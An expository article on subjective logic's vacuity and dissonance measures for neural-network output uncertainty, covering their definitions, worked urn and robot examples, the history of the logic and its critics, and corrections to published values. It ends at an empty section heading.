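# Vacuity and dissonance: subjective-logic measures of uncertainty in neural network outputs

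## Background: probabilities, evidence and subjective opinions

Vacuity and dissonance are measures of uncertainty from subjective logic, a probabilistic logic that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang began developing in 1996. Vacuity measures a lack of evidence, and dissonance measures conflict within the evidence. Machine-learning researchers now compute both from the outputs of neural networks, hoping to tell when they can trust an output and when a person should decide instead.

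Suppose a network steers a warehouse robot, and at some junction it gives probability 1/3 to each of three actions: go left, go right, or wait. The operator can't tell from these numbers alone which of two situations produced them. The training data may have held thousands of similar junctions where all three actions worked about equally well, in which case any choice will do and the operator can leave the robot alone. Or it may have held nothing like this junction, in which case the even split has no evidence behind it and the operator should step in.

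### What a probability vector leaves out

The network in this example is a policy network: it takes in a description of the current situation and puts out a probability for each available action. The agent then draws an action at random with those probabilities, or simply takes the most probable one. The last step of the computation is normally the softmax function. The network first produces a raw score $z_i$ for each action, which can be any real number, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

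$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which makes it positive, then divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the results sum to 1. Most classifiers end with this step, so their class probabilities have the same form as action probabilities.

Softmax responds only to the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 9, 8 and 7, because adding a constant to every score multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor. If the general level of the scores carried any information about how much the network had learned, softmax has thrown it away. (It may well have carried none. Ordinary training puts no pressure on the general level, so going back to the raw scores does not automatically recover the evidence.)

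Action probabilities also mean something slightly different from class probabilities. Training pushes a classifier's probabilities toward the frequencies of the labels, so a probability of 0.7 is meant to estimate how often that label is right. Reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward reward. If the policy gives an action a probability of 0.7, the agent will take that action 70% of the time, but the chance that it is the best action may differ.

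The standard summary of how spread out such a vector is, for actions or classes, is its Shannon entropy, here called predictive entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one outcome has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$ for $K$ outcomes, when all are equally probable. For the robot it is $\log_2 3$, about 1.585 bits, whichever of the two stories is true. The largest probability, the gap between the top two, and any other function of the three probabilities alone are also the same in both stories, so telling the stories apart requires additional information.

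Machine-learning researchers usually distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself and remains however much data one collects, like uncertainty about the next throw of a die known to be fair. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with data, like uncertainty about whether the die is loaded. The subjective-logic literature does not always follow this usage. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) uses the possibly loaded die as an example of *aleatory* uncertainty, which more throws would reduce, and keeps "epistemic" for uncertainty about single events, such as who killed President Kennedy. Here both words have their machine-learning sense.

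### From counts to opinions

A probability leaves out the amount of evidence behind it. The simplest kind of evidence is a count. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2013), a draft of a later book, uses the example of an urn of balls with three different markings in unknown proportions. An observer repeatedly draws a ball, notes its marking and puts it back. After eight draws, the three markings have come up 6, 1 and 1 times.

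In the Bayesian approach, the observer's belief about the urn's proportions is a probability distribution over all the proportions it could have. The Dirichlet distribution is a convenient choice because updating it only requires addition. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_i$ per outcome, and each new ball of marking $i$ adds 1 to $\alpha_i$. Its density at a probability vector $p$ is proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{\alpha_i - 1}$. The distribution is broad when counts are low, so many proportions remain plausible, and it narrows to a peak around the observed frequencies as the counts grow. For two outcomes, it is called the Beta distribution.

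Jøsang defines each parameter's starting value, before the first draw, as the product of a base rate and a prior weight. The base rate $a_i$ is the prior probability of outcome $i$, by default $1/K$. The prior weight $W$ is the number of observations the prior is equivalent to. If $r_i$ is the evidence for outcome $i$, the parameters are $\alpha_i = r_i + W a_i$.

A subjective opinion carries the same information in another form. It has a belief mass $b_i$ for each outcome, one uncertainty mass $u$ (the vacuity) and the base rates:

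$$b_i = \frac{r_i}{W + \sum_j r_j}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{W + \sum_j r_j}, \qquad p_i = b_i + a_i u$$

The belief masses and $u$ sum to 1. The last formula gives the projected probability, which is the ordinary probability that the opinion implies. Each outcome keeps its belief mass and receives a share of the uncommitted mass in proportion to its base rate.

The form of the mapping follows from two requirements. The projected probability must equal the mean of the Dirichlet distribution, $(r_i + W a_i)/(W + \sum_j r_j)$, and each belief mass must grow with the evidence for its outcome while $u$ falls with the total evidence. Splitting the mean into its evidence and prior terms gives $b_i$ and $a_i u$, respectively. The mapping can be inverted with $r_i = W b_i / u$ when $u$ is above zero. An opinion with $u = 0$ would require infinite evidence, so Jøsang calls such opinions dogmatic.

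For the urn, with $W = 2$ and base rates of 1/3, the total is 8 + 2 = 10. The belief masses are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the vacuity is 0.2, and the first marking has a projected probability of 0.6 + 0.2/3, or 0.67. The table compares this urn with three others that have equal tallies for every marking.

| Draws of each marking | Belief masses | Vacuity | Projected probabilities | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
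| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.585 bits |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.585 bits |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.585 bits |
| 6, 1, 1 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 1.25 bits |

The first and third rows are the two stories about the robot. They have identical probabilities and entropies, but their vacuities are 1 and 0.06. The third row also has high dissonance, because three sizeable belief masses support three different outcomes. Of the last two rows, the 6, 1, 1 urn is less uncertain by entropy but more uncertain by vacuity.

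Both constants matter in practice. Jøsang illustrates the importance of the base rate with a doctor who has not yet examined a new patient and so has no evidence about an infection. The doctor's opinion is completely vacuous, and with the default base rate it would project to a 50% chance of disease. If the base rate is instead set to the disease's actual frequency in the population, the opinion projects to that frequency, which is a more sensible estimate.

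The prior weight $W$ is harder to choose. Jøsang usually sets it to 2, which makes the starting distribution uniform when there are two outcomes with equal base rates, so every proportion is equally plausible. A uniform start over $K$ outcomes needs $W = K$, but when $K$ is large, evidence then shifts the probabilities very slowly. With 100 outcomes and $W = 100$, 100 observations that all show the same outcome still leave its probability at about one half, whereas $W = 2$ gives 0.98. *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2022) proposes a weight that starts at $K$ and changes as evidence comes in. Evidential networks, which output evidence directly, normally keep $W = K$. That choice would raise the urn's vacuity from 0.20 to 3/11, or 0.27, for the same evidence. A vacuity therefore means little without its $W$, and vacuities computed with different weights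 are not comparable.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of reserving some belief for "don't know" predates subjective logic. In the 1960s Arthur Dempster developed a theory of upper and lower probabilities, which Glenn Shafer extended in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). In Dempster-Shafer theory, an observer distributes a total belief mass of 1 over sets of outcomes as well as single outcomes. Mass on the set {left, right} means "one of these two, but no idea which", and mass on the set of all outcomes means complete ignorance. Ordinary probability has no separate way to represent ignorance. Jøsang remarks in the 2013 draft that a probability of 0.5 for a fair coin and a probability of 0.5 for life on some distant planet are the same number, although the first is quite informative and the second reflects very little knowledge.

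Jøsang came to the subject from computer security. In the 2016 book *Subjective Logic*, Jøsang recalls needing a formal representation of trust for a doctoral project and finding no adequate model in the literature. The first version of the logic, published in 1997, described an opinion about a yes-or-no proposition with three numbers: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001) added a fourth number, then called relative atomicity and now the base rate, and the mapping to Beta distributions given above.

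The 2001 article also uses a puzzle from the economist Daniel Ellsberg to show the purpose of the uncertainty value. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities justifies both preferences. Expressed as opinions, red has belief 1/3 and uncertainty 0, while black has belief 0 and uncertainty 2/3. Both project to a probability of 1/3. When projected probabilities are equal, Jøsang's rule for comparing opinions favours the less uncertain one, which yields both popular choices. Jøsang stipulated this rule partly because it agrees with Ellsberg's findings.

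For opinions with more than two outcomes, dissonance is a newer measure than vacuity. Jøsang, Cho and Chen introduced it in a 2018 article, noting that earlier work had covered only yes-or-no opinions.

### The objection to the Beta distribution

In *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* (2014), Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend subjective logic for combining information from several sources. Part of their criticism concerns the mapping between opinions and distributions, which is needed to compute vacuity from a Dirichlet distribution.

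Dezert and colleagues read an opinion in the Dempster-Shafer way, as an interval in which the unknown probability lies between $b$ and $b + u$. On this reading, choosing a Beta distribution is arbitrary, because two end points do not determine the shape of a distribution between them. An example from the 2001 article shows how much the interval and Beta readings differ. After 7 successes and 1 failure, the opinion has $b = 0.7$ and $u = 0.2$, which on the interval reading puts the probability between 0.7 and 0.9. The corresponding Beta distribution, with parameters 8 and 2, places about 42% of its weight outside that interval, so the two readings cannot both be right. Jøsang had rejected the interval reading in 2001, arguing that nobody can know even the bounds on a real event's probability with certainty. Dezert and colleagues call that position "unconventional and disputable". Where the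 evidence is a set of counts, the Beta distribution follows from Bayes' rule and a Beta prior, and their objection is weak. It is more reasonable where an expert simply states an opinion, or where someone labels a network's outputs as evidence, because the shape of the distribution is then an assumption.

They also complain that the mapping keeps changing, listing versions from 1997, 2003 and the 2013 draft and asking which is correct. The mapping changed only once, by 2001. Under the 1997 formulas, the distribution with parameters 8 and 2 corresponds to a vacuity of 0.11, and with a base rate of one half the opinion projects to 0.83, although the distribution's mean is 0.80. The later version, already in the 2001 article, fixes this mismatch and gives a vacuity of 0.20. The "third" version, which they give as $\alpha = 1 + r$, is the general formula $\alpha = r + Wa$ with $W = 2$ and a base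 rate of one half. The general formula appears in the draft dated 18 February 2013 and in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), a recent application to safety arguments.

They also point out that the mapping is not one-to-one, since a Beta distribution has two parameters and an opinion has three free numbers. This is correct if the base rate is unknown. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (2018) gives the inverse formulas, which take the base rate as an input. For two outcomes, however, vacuity does not depend on the base rate, because its inverse formula is $u = W/(\alpha + \beta)$. With $W = 2$, parameters of 8 and 2 give a vacuity of 0.2 whether the base rate is 0.5 or 0.9, but the belief masses change from 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.62 and 0.18. Dissonance depends on the belief masses, so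 it can change too. Fixing the base rates in advance, usually at $1/K$, removes the ambiguity.

The rest of the critique mostly concerns the rule for merging two opinions. Dezert and colleagues find it illogical that the product of two sources' belief in the same proposition does not count directly toward the merged belief. In terms of counts, the rule looks reasonable because it adds the two sources' tallies. If two observers each saw 7 successes and 1 failure, the merged tally is 14 and 2, and belief rises from 0.70 to 0.78. This assumes that the two sets of observations are separate. Jøsang (2018), in *Categories of Belief Fusion*, later argued that no single merging rule suits every situation and reserved this one for independent evidence. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) criticizes a different operator, which discounts advice from a source of doubtful reliability, and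 fixes it by rebuilding the algebra on evidence, the side of the mapping that Dezert and colleagues distrust.

Jøsang does not seem to have answered the 2014 paper by name. In the preface to his 2016 book, he promises to harmonise earlier notation and correct published operators where needed, which is a general concession. Lance Kaplan, a collaborator of Jøsang's who sides with the Bayesians, is more direct in the foreword, writing that "much work is needed" to establish when the logic's fast operations approximate exact Bayesian reasoning well. Jøsang had found one such discrepancy in 2001. Combining two completely vacuous opinions with the logical AND gives the right mean, 0.25, but a slightly different curve from the exact calculation, and his article lists an imperfect mapping among the possible causes. These problems do not affect someone who only reads vacuity off a single distribution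 and never combines opinions. For that use, the doubtful step is treating a network's output as evidence.

### How to test a trust score

A measure of uncertainty, however it is derived, is useful only if it is high when the output is less trustworthy. Researchers test this in three main ways, most of which use the same statistic.

That statistic is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is computed from the uncertainty scores of a classifier's outputs on a labeled test set, with the classifier's mistakes as the positive cases. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting half. For example, if two mistakes have vacuities of 0.8 and 0.4, and three correct answers have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the mistake has the higher vacuity in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC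 is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but tends to be higher for correct answers than for mistakes.

AUROC depends only on how vacuity ranks the outputs. Halving every vacuity leaves it unchanged, so a good value does not show that a vacuity of 0.2 means anything in particular, and it does not determine the threshold for flagging outputs. AUROC can also make a score look more useful than it is when mistakes are rare. Suppose there are 10 mistakes among 10,000 outputs, and a threshold catches nine of them while flagging 10% of the correct answers. The AUROC could still be above 0.95, but the operator would have to look through about a thousand false alarms to find the nine mistakes.

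Detecting out-of-distribution inputs uses the same arithmetic with different positive cases. The experimenter mixes ordinary test inputs with inputs of a kind absent from training, such as photographs of clothing given to a network trained only on handwritten digits, and checks whether the unfamiliar ones score higher. Vacuity should have its best chance of doing well on this test, because it is meant to measure missing evidence. However, the result depends heavily on the choice of unfamiliar data, since clothing is easier to tell from ordinary digits than a digit in unusual handwriting is. A score can do well on this test and badly on the previous one, because many mistakes occur on familiar inputs that lie between two classes.

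Abstention is the test closest to actual use. The system passes the inputs with the highest uncertainty to a person instead of answering them, and the experimenter measures the error rate on the rest. If a classifier makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers and the 200 most uncertain answers contain 70 of them, the error rate on the other 800 falls from 10% to 3.75%. Declining 200 answers at random would, on average, leave it at 10%. Any newer measure also has to beat declining the answers with the highest predictive entropy. For an agent, there is often no correct label to check against, so the test has to measure whether reward rises or accidents fall when a person or a safe fallback takes over at uncertain moments.

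## How vacuity and dissonance are defined and calculated

Vacuity, $u = W/(W + \sum_j r_j)$, depends only on the total amount of evidence. Drawing 30 balls of one marking from an urn gives the same vacuity as drawing 10 balls of each of three markings, although the next draw is much easier to guess in the first case. Dissonance, which Jøsang and colleagues defined in 2018 from the belief masses alone, distinguishes the two cases.

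### From balance to dissonance

The calculation starts by comparing outcomes in pairs. For two belief masses $b_i$ and $b_j$, the balance is

$$\mathrm{Bal}(b_i, b_j) = 1 - \frac{|b_i - b_j|}{b_i + b_j}$$

The balance between two belief masses $b_i$ and $b_j$ is $1 - |b_i - b_j|/(b_i + b_j)$. It is 1 when the masses are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. It also equals $2\min(b_i, b_j)/(b_i + b_j)$, the smaller mass divided by the average of the two. Balance depends only on the ratio of the masses, so masses of 0.4 and 0.2 have the same balance, 0.67, as masses of 0.04 and 0.02.

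Dissonance then combines the balances:

$$\mathrm{Diss} = \sum_i b_i \, \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} b_j \, \mathrm{Bal}(b_j, b_i)}{\sum_{j \neq i} b_j}$$

For each outcome $i$, the fraction is its average balance with the other outcomes, weighted by their belief masses. The formula multiplies this average by $b_i$, so outcomes with more belief count for more, and then sums over all outcomes.

The urn from the background section with draws of 6, 1 and 1 has belief masses of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 and a vacuity of 0.2. The first marking has a balance of 0.2/0.7, or 0.286, with each of the others, so it contributes 0.6 × 0.286 = 0.171. The second marking has a balance of 0.286 with the first and 1 with the third. Its weighted average is (0.6 × 0.286 + 0.1 × 1)/0.7 = 0.388, so it contributes 0.039, and the third marking contributes the same. These contributions sum to a dissonance of 0.25. For the urn with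 10 draws of each marking, every balance is 1, so the dissonance equals the total belief, 0.94.

With only two classes, the dissonance formula reduces to $2\min(b_1, b_2)$, twice the smaller belief mass. The same holds when there are more classes but only two have any belief, which makes published values easy to check by hand. In general, the calculation needs one balance for every pair of classes, which means 45 balances for ten classes and about half a million for a thousand.

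Dissonance does not depend on how many outcomes are tied. A two-way tie with masses of 0.49 each and a three-way tie with masses of 0.327 each both give 0.98. However, it changes with how finely the designer divides the labels. Suppose a classifier has belief masses of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, giving a dissonance of 1. If the designer replaces "dog" with two breeds and the dog belief splits evenly between them, the masses become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the dissonance falls to 0.72, even though belief is still evenly divided between cat and dog.

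A high dissonance value also does not identify the cause of the conflict. Jøsang and colleagues mention faulty sensors, deliberate deception, and a situation that changes between observations as possible causes. For the warehouse robot, the cause could also be more harmless: several actions may work equally well.

### Three standard cases

Papers on evidential networks often illustrate the two measures with the same three Dirichlet distributions. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2020) gives the parameters as (50, 1, 1), (50, 50, 50) and (1, 1, 1). These networks use $W = K$, here 3, with equal base rates, so each parameter $\alpha_i$ is the evidence for class $i$ plus 1. The parameters sum to the strength $S$, which equals the total evidence plus $W$. Vacuity is therefore $W/S$, and each belief mass is $(\alpha_i - 1)/S$.

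For (50, 1, 1), the strength is 52 and the vacuity is 3/52, or 0.058. All the belief, 49/52, is assigned to the first class, so the dissonance is 0. For (50, 50, 50), the strength is 150, the vacuity is 0.02, and three equal belief masses of 49/150 give a dissonance of 0.98. For (1, 1, 1), there is no evidence, so the vacuity is 1 and the dissonance is 0. The table adds two less extreme cases and a third measure, monosonance, which is defined below.

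| Dirichlet parameters | Evidence | Belief masses | Vacuity | Dissonance | Monosonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 1, 1 | 49, 0, 0 | 0.942, 0, 0 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.942 |
| 50, 50, 50 | 49, 49, 49 | 0.327, 0.327, 0.327 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20, 20, 50 | 19, 19, 49 | 0.211, 0.211, 0.544 | 0.033 | 0.592 | 0.374 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

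Between the second and third cases, which match the two stories about the robot, vacuity and dissonance trade places almost completely.

Hu and colleagues call the three triples in these examples "evidence measures", but they are Dirichlet parameters, which already include the prior. A reader who treats (1, 1, 1) as evidence and adds the prior again gets the last row of the table, where vacuity and dissonance are both 0.5.

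### Why vacuity and dissonance cannot both be high

The 2018 article also defines monosonance, which is high when a single outcome has most of the belief. Its formula is the one for dissonance with each balance replaced by the corresponding imbalance:

$$\mathrm{Mono} = \sum_i b_i \, \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} b_j \, (1 - \mathrm{Bal}(b_j, b_i))}{\sum_{j \neq i} b_j}$$

For any outcome $i$, the fraction in this formula and the fraction in the dissonance formula are averages with the same weights. One averages the balances and the other averages 1 minus the balances, so the two fractions add up to 1. Adding the formulas therefore leaves just $\sum_i b_i$, the total belief, which is $1 - u$. Hence

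$$u + \mathrm{Diss} + \mathrm{Mono} = 1$$

(An opinion with only one non-zero belief mass needs a convention, which is discussed below.)

The identity assumes that all belief is assigned to single outcomes. Subjective logic also has a more general kind of opinion that can assign belief to a set of outcomes, as when a colour-blind observer is sure that a ball is red or green but can't tell which. Belief assigned to sets creates vagueness, and belief assigned to sets nested inside one another creates consonance. An ordinary classifier outputs one number for each class and none for sets of classes, so its opinions have neither vagueness nor consonance. The 2018 article uses a normalising factor to make its measures sum to 1, but for ordinary opinions that factor equals 1.

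Dissonance therefore cannot exceed $1 - u$. If the vacuity is 0.9, for example, the dissonance is at most 0.1. The highest value that both can reach together is 0.5. Zhao, Ou and colleagues (2019) remark in *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* that high dissonance can occur even when vacuity is high, which contradicts this bound. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), proves the correct bound by replacing every balance in the dissonance formula with its maximum of 1, which leaves only the total belief.

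However, Zhao then goes too far the other way, concluding that higher vacuity leads to lower dissonance and that the two may not increase together. The bound only limits how high dissonance can be at a given vacuity, so the two can't both be close to 1, but they can increase together. For example, going from parameters (50, 1, 1) to (5, 5, 1) raises the vacuity from 0.058 to 0.27 and the dissonance from 0 to 0.73.

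In *Uncertainty-based Decision Making Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019) trained agents to choose paths through a network of trust relationships. One version of the agent earned more reward for higher monosonance. Since monosonance is 1 minus the sum of vacuity and dissonance, this reward penalised the two equally. With two outcomes, monosonance is the difference between the two belief masses.

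Dissonance also depends on the amount of evidence, not just on how much it conflicts. Balance depends only on the ratios between beliefs, so the dissonance of any opinion is its total belief, $1 - u$, multiplied by a number that depends only on the proportions of the evidence. One unit of evidence for each of three classes is as evenly split as 49 units for each, but the dissonance is 0.5 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. A low dissonance can thus mean that one outcome dominates or that there is hardly any evidence, and the vacuity is needed to tell which. Dividing the dissonance by $1 - u$ would isolate the split, but a thousandth of a unit of evidence for each class would then count as total conflict.

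### Checking published values

Readers can use these relations to find errors in reported results. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, including Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2026) shows an evidential network's output for a photograph of a cat. The belief masses are 0.35 for cat, 0.37 for dog and 0 for everything else, with a vacuity of 0.28 and a dissonance of 0.70. These values are consistent, since the masses and vacuity sum to 1 and the dissonance is twice the smaller nonzero mass.

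Their example from a brain scan does not. The network sorts scans into four stages of dementia, and the reported belief masses are 0.49 for very mild dementia, 0.36 for mild dementia and 0 for the other two. The dissonance of 0.71 agrees with these masses, allowing for rounding, but the reported vacuity is 0.37, which brings the total to 1.22. If the belief masses are right, the vacuity should be about 0.15. This affects the interpretation, because Jeong and colleagues describe the scan as a case of both conflicting and insufficient evidence. On the corrected figure it is mostly conflict. (The paper's heat maps of dissonance across an image use a different pairwise formula, so this check does not apply to them.)

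For the (20, 20, 50) row of the table, Zhao, Ou and colleagues correctly report a dissonance of 0.592 but give the vacuity as 0.33. The strength is 90, so the vacuity is 3/90, or 0.033. The published figure is probably missing a zero.

Two formulas are also misprinted. In the 2018 article, the mapping from evidence to opinions with more than two outcomes leaves $W$ out of the denominators. For the 6, 1, 1 urn, that version gives belief masses of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 and a vacuity of 0.25, which sum to 1.25 instead of 1. Before the first draw, it divides by zero. The omission is evidently a mistake, because the article's own formula for two outcomes includes $W$.

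The other misprint is in the reinforcement-learning paper by Zhao, Hu and colleagues, which gives the balance as $(1 - |b_j - b_k|)/(b_j + b_k)$, with the 1 inside the numerator. This is harder to spot because it gives the right answer for two masses of 0.5. But for two masses of 0.1 and a vacuity of 0.8, it gives a balance of 5 and a dissonance of 1, when the true dissonance is 0.2. The misprinted dissonance stays at its maximum as the evidence shrinks evenly toward zero, so it would confuse missing evidence with conflicting evidence, which the measures are meant to separate. One of the paper's agents received 1 minus the dissonance as part of its reward, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to check which formula the code uses.

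### When only one outcome has any belief

The dissonance formula is undefined when all the evidence supports one outcome, because the other outcomes' belief masses are all zero and the fraction for the favoured outcome is 0/0. Jøsang and colleagues say to treat such fractions as 1. Taken literally, this rule makes the dissonance equal to the favoured outcome's belief mass.

The literal rule gives absurd results for a pair of two-class examples from *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021). Parameters of (1, 99) represent a confident prediction, and parameters of (50, 50) represent an even conflict. The correct dissonances are 0 and 0.98, but the literal rule gives 0.98 for both. It also breaks the sum-to-1 identity, since the confident prediction would have a vacuity of 0.02, a dissonance of 0.98 and a monosonance of 0.98.

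By continuity, dissonance should be 0 when all the evidence supports one class. Suppose the evidence is 49 units for one class and 0.01 for each of two others. No fraction is 0/0, and the dissonance is 0.0004. As the two small amounts shrink to zero, every balance with the favoured class does too, and the dissonance approaches 0. Under the literal rule, it would jump to 0.94 when they reached zero. The 2018 article notes that monosonance approaches the larger belief mass as the smaller one vanishes, which leaves no dissonance. Treating 0/0 as 1 is correct for monosonance, and the rule may have been stated too broadly.

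This case is fairly common because many evidential networks end with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, so they can output exactly zero evidence for every class but one. Such predictions are the network's most one-sided, yet the literal rule would give them some of the highest dissonances in the dataset.

Later papers handle the problem in different ways:

- Zhao, Ou and colleagues repeat the rule from 2018. They also set dissonance to 0 when every belief mass is zero, which does not help when one mass is positive.
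- *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (2020) and Zhao's thesis drop the old rule and keep the one for completely vacuous opinions. Neither gives an explicit value for a single positive mass.
- Hu and colleagues set the balance to 0 whenever either mass is zero. So do Guo, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making*, with Jøsang as a co-author.

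Even the last convention leaves the outer fraction at 0/0, but the intended value is clearly zero, because Hu and colleagues list (50, 1, 1) as a case of low dissonance. In code, adding a tiny constant to the denominator gives this value, since the numerator is zero. A published dissonance value is hard to interpret without knowing which convention produced it, particularly if the network often puts all its evidence on one class.

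### How the prior weight changes the numbers

Suppose a network outputs ten units of evidence in total over ten classes. With $W = 10$, the usual choice for an evidential network with ten classes, the vacuity is 10/20, or 0.5. With $W = 2$, it is 2/12, or 0.17. An operator who reviews every output with a vacuity above 0.3 would review this one only with $W = 10$. Vacuity falls to one half when the total evidence equals $W$. It falls to 0.1 when the evidence reaches nine times $W$, which is 18 units with $W = 2$ but 9,000 units for a thousand-class network with $W = K$.

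The mathematics does not determine the value of $W$. Hu and colleagues describe $W = K$ as a default of subjective logic, but Jøsang usually sets $W = 2$, which equals $K$ only when there are two outcomes. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) object in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* that subjective logic does not require $W = K$ and that this choice leads to odd predictions when there are many classes, as in the 100-class example in the background section.

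Chen and colleagues explain the choice as a trade-off between the proportions of the evidence and its amount. If $W$ were zero, the projected probabilities would depend only on the proportions, and a hundredth of a unit for one class would be as convincing as a thousand units. When $W$ is positive, an outcome with evidence $e$ can have a projected probability of at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{1}{e/W + 1}$$

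and it reaches this limit only if no other outcome has any evidence. With ten classes and all ten units on one of them, the limit is 0.55 for $W = 10$ and 0.85 for $W = 2$. Chen and colleagues doubt that one value suits every task, and recommend tuning $W$ like any other setting of the network.

If the evidence stays the same, changing $W$ changes every vacuity but not their order, because more total evidence always means less vacuity. The AUROC of vacuity is therefore unchanged. The order of dissonances, however, can change. Suppose one input has one unit of evidence for each of ten classes, and another has 65 units for one class and 35 for a second. With $W = 10$, their dissonances are 0.50 and 0.64, so the second input has the higher dissonance. With $W = 2$, they are 0.83 and 0.69, so the first does. A comparison of dissonance scores from two papers can thus depend on $W$ even if both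 networks output identical evidence. In practice the evidence will usually differ too, because $W$ enters the training loss and so affects how much evidence a network learns to output.

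## Deriving an opinion from action probabilities alone

The formulas for vacuity and dissonance take evidence or belief masses as input, but an ordinary policy network outputs only action probabilities. Deriving an opinion from these requires inverting $p_i = b_i + a_i u$, and many opinions give the same probabilities.

An opinion over $K$ actions has $2K - 1$ free parameters: $K - 1$ probabilities, $K - 1$ base rates and the vacuity. A Dirichlet distribution has only $K$, so converting it back into an opinion requires choosing the base rates, as *Using Subjective Logic to Estimate Uncertainty in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2020) notes. A probability vector has only $K - 1$, so converting it into an opinion requires choosing the vacuity as well.

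Jøsang's 2013 draft lists several opinions about a yes-or-no question that all project to a probability of 1/2. One has belief and disbelief of 1/2 each and no vacuity, which would require infinite evidence. Another has belief and disbelief of 1/4 each and a vacuity of 1/2, which results from one observation each way. A third has a vacuity of 1 and no evidence.

The warehouse robot has the same problem. If its three actions have probability 1/3 each and equal base rates, any vacuity $u$ from 0 to 1 fits, with the remaining belief split evenly among the actions. The dissonance is then $1 - u$. The network's output doesn't determine $u$, so whoever picks it decides whether the operator sees conflicting evidence or missing evidence.

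### No vacuity or as much as possible

The simplest choice is to set each belief mass equal to the action's probability, which leaves $u = 0$. Jøsang's tutorial slides, *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic* (2016), describe such dogmatic opinions as equivalent to probabilities. This is right for calculation, because the logic's operators then give the same results as ordinary probability calculus. But a dogmatic opinion implies infinite evidence, which no network has, so it is a poor description of what a network has learned. Jøsang warns against this reading in the 2013 draft and would assume that every ordinary probability comes with some uncertainty. A vacuity of 0 for every input is also useless as a warning signal.

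Vacuity maximisation goes to the other extreme and picks the largest vacuity that the probabilities allow. Rearranging the projection formula gives

$$b_i = p_i - a_i u$$

Raising $u$ lowers every belief mass, and none of them may become negative. So $a_i u \le p_i$, or $u \le p_i / a_i$, must hold for every action. The action with the smallest ratio sets the limit:

$$u = \min_i \frac{p_i}{a_i}$$

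The limit never exceeds 1. If every ratio were above 1, every probability would be larger than its base rate, which is impossible because the probabilities and the base rates each sum to 1.

Jøsang's 2018 article on merging opinions derives the rule in the same way and illustrates it geometrically. With three outcomes, every opinion is a point in a tetrahedron, and the point's height above the base represents its vacuity. Opinions with the same projected probabilities lie on a straight line rising from the base. Vacuity maximisation moves the opinion up this line until it reaches a side face, where at least one belief mass is 0.

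The table applies both rules to four probability vectors, with base rates of 1/3.

| Action probabilities | Dissonance if $u = 0$ | Belief masses after maximisation | Maximised vacuity | Dissonance after maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.85, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.45, 0.40, 0 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.49, 0.48, 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
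| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

For action probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the smallest ratio of probability to base rate is 0.05 divided by 1/3, so the vacuity is 0.15. Subtracting a third of that, 0.05, from each probability leaves belief masses of 0.85, 0 and 0. The dissonance is 0 because only one belief mass is positive. For 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the vacuity is 0.03, and subtracting 0.01 from each probability leaves belief masses of 0.49, 0.48 and 0. The dissonance is twice the smaller of the two positive masses, or 0.96.

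The two rules give nearly the same result when two actions have almost all the probability and are about equally likely. The even three-way split is total conflict under one rule and total ignorance under the other. Surprisingly, the maximised vacuity is five times as high for a network that puts 90% on one action as for a network that splits most of its probability almost evenly between two.

### The least evidence that fits

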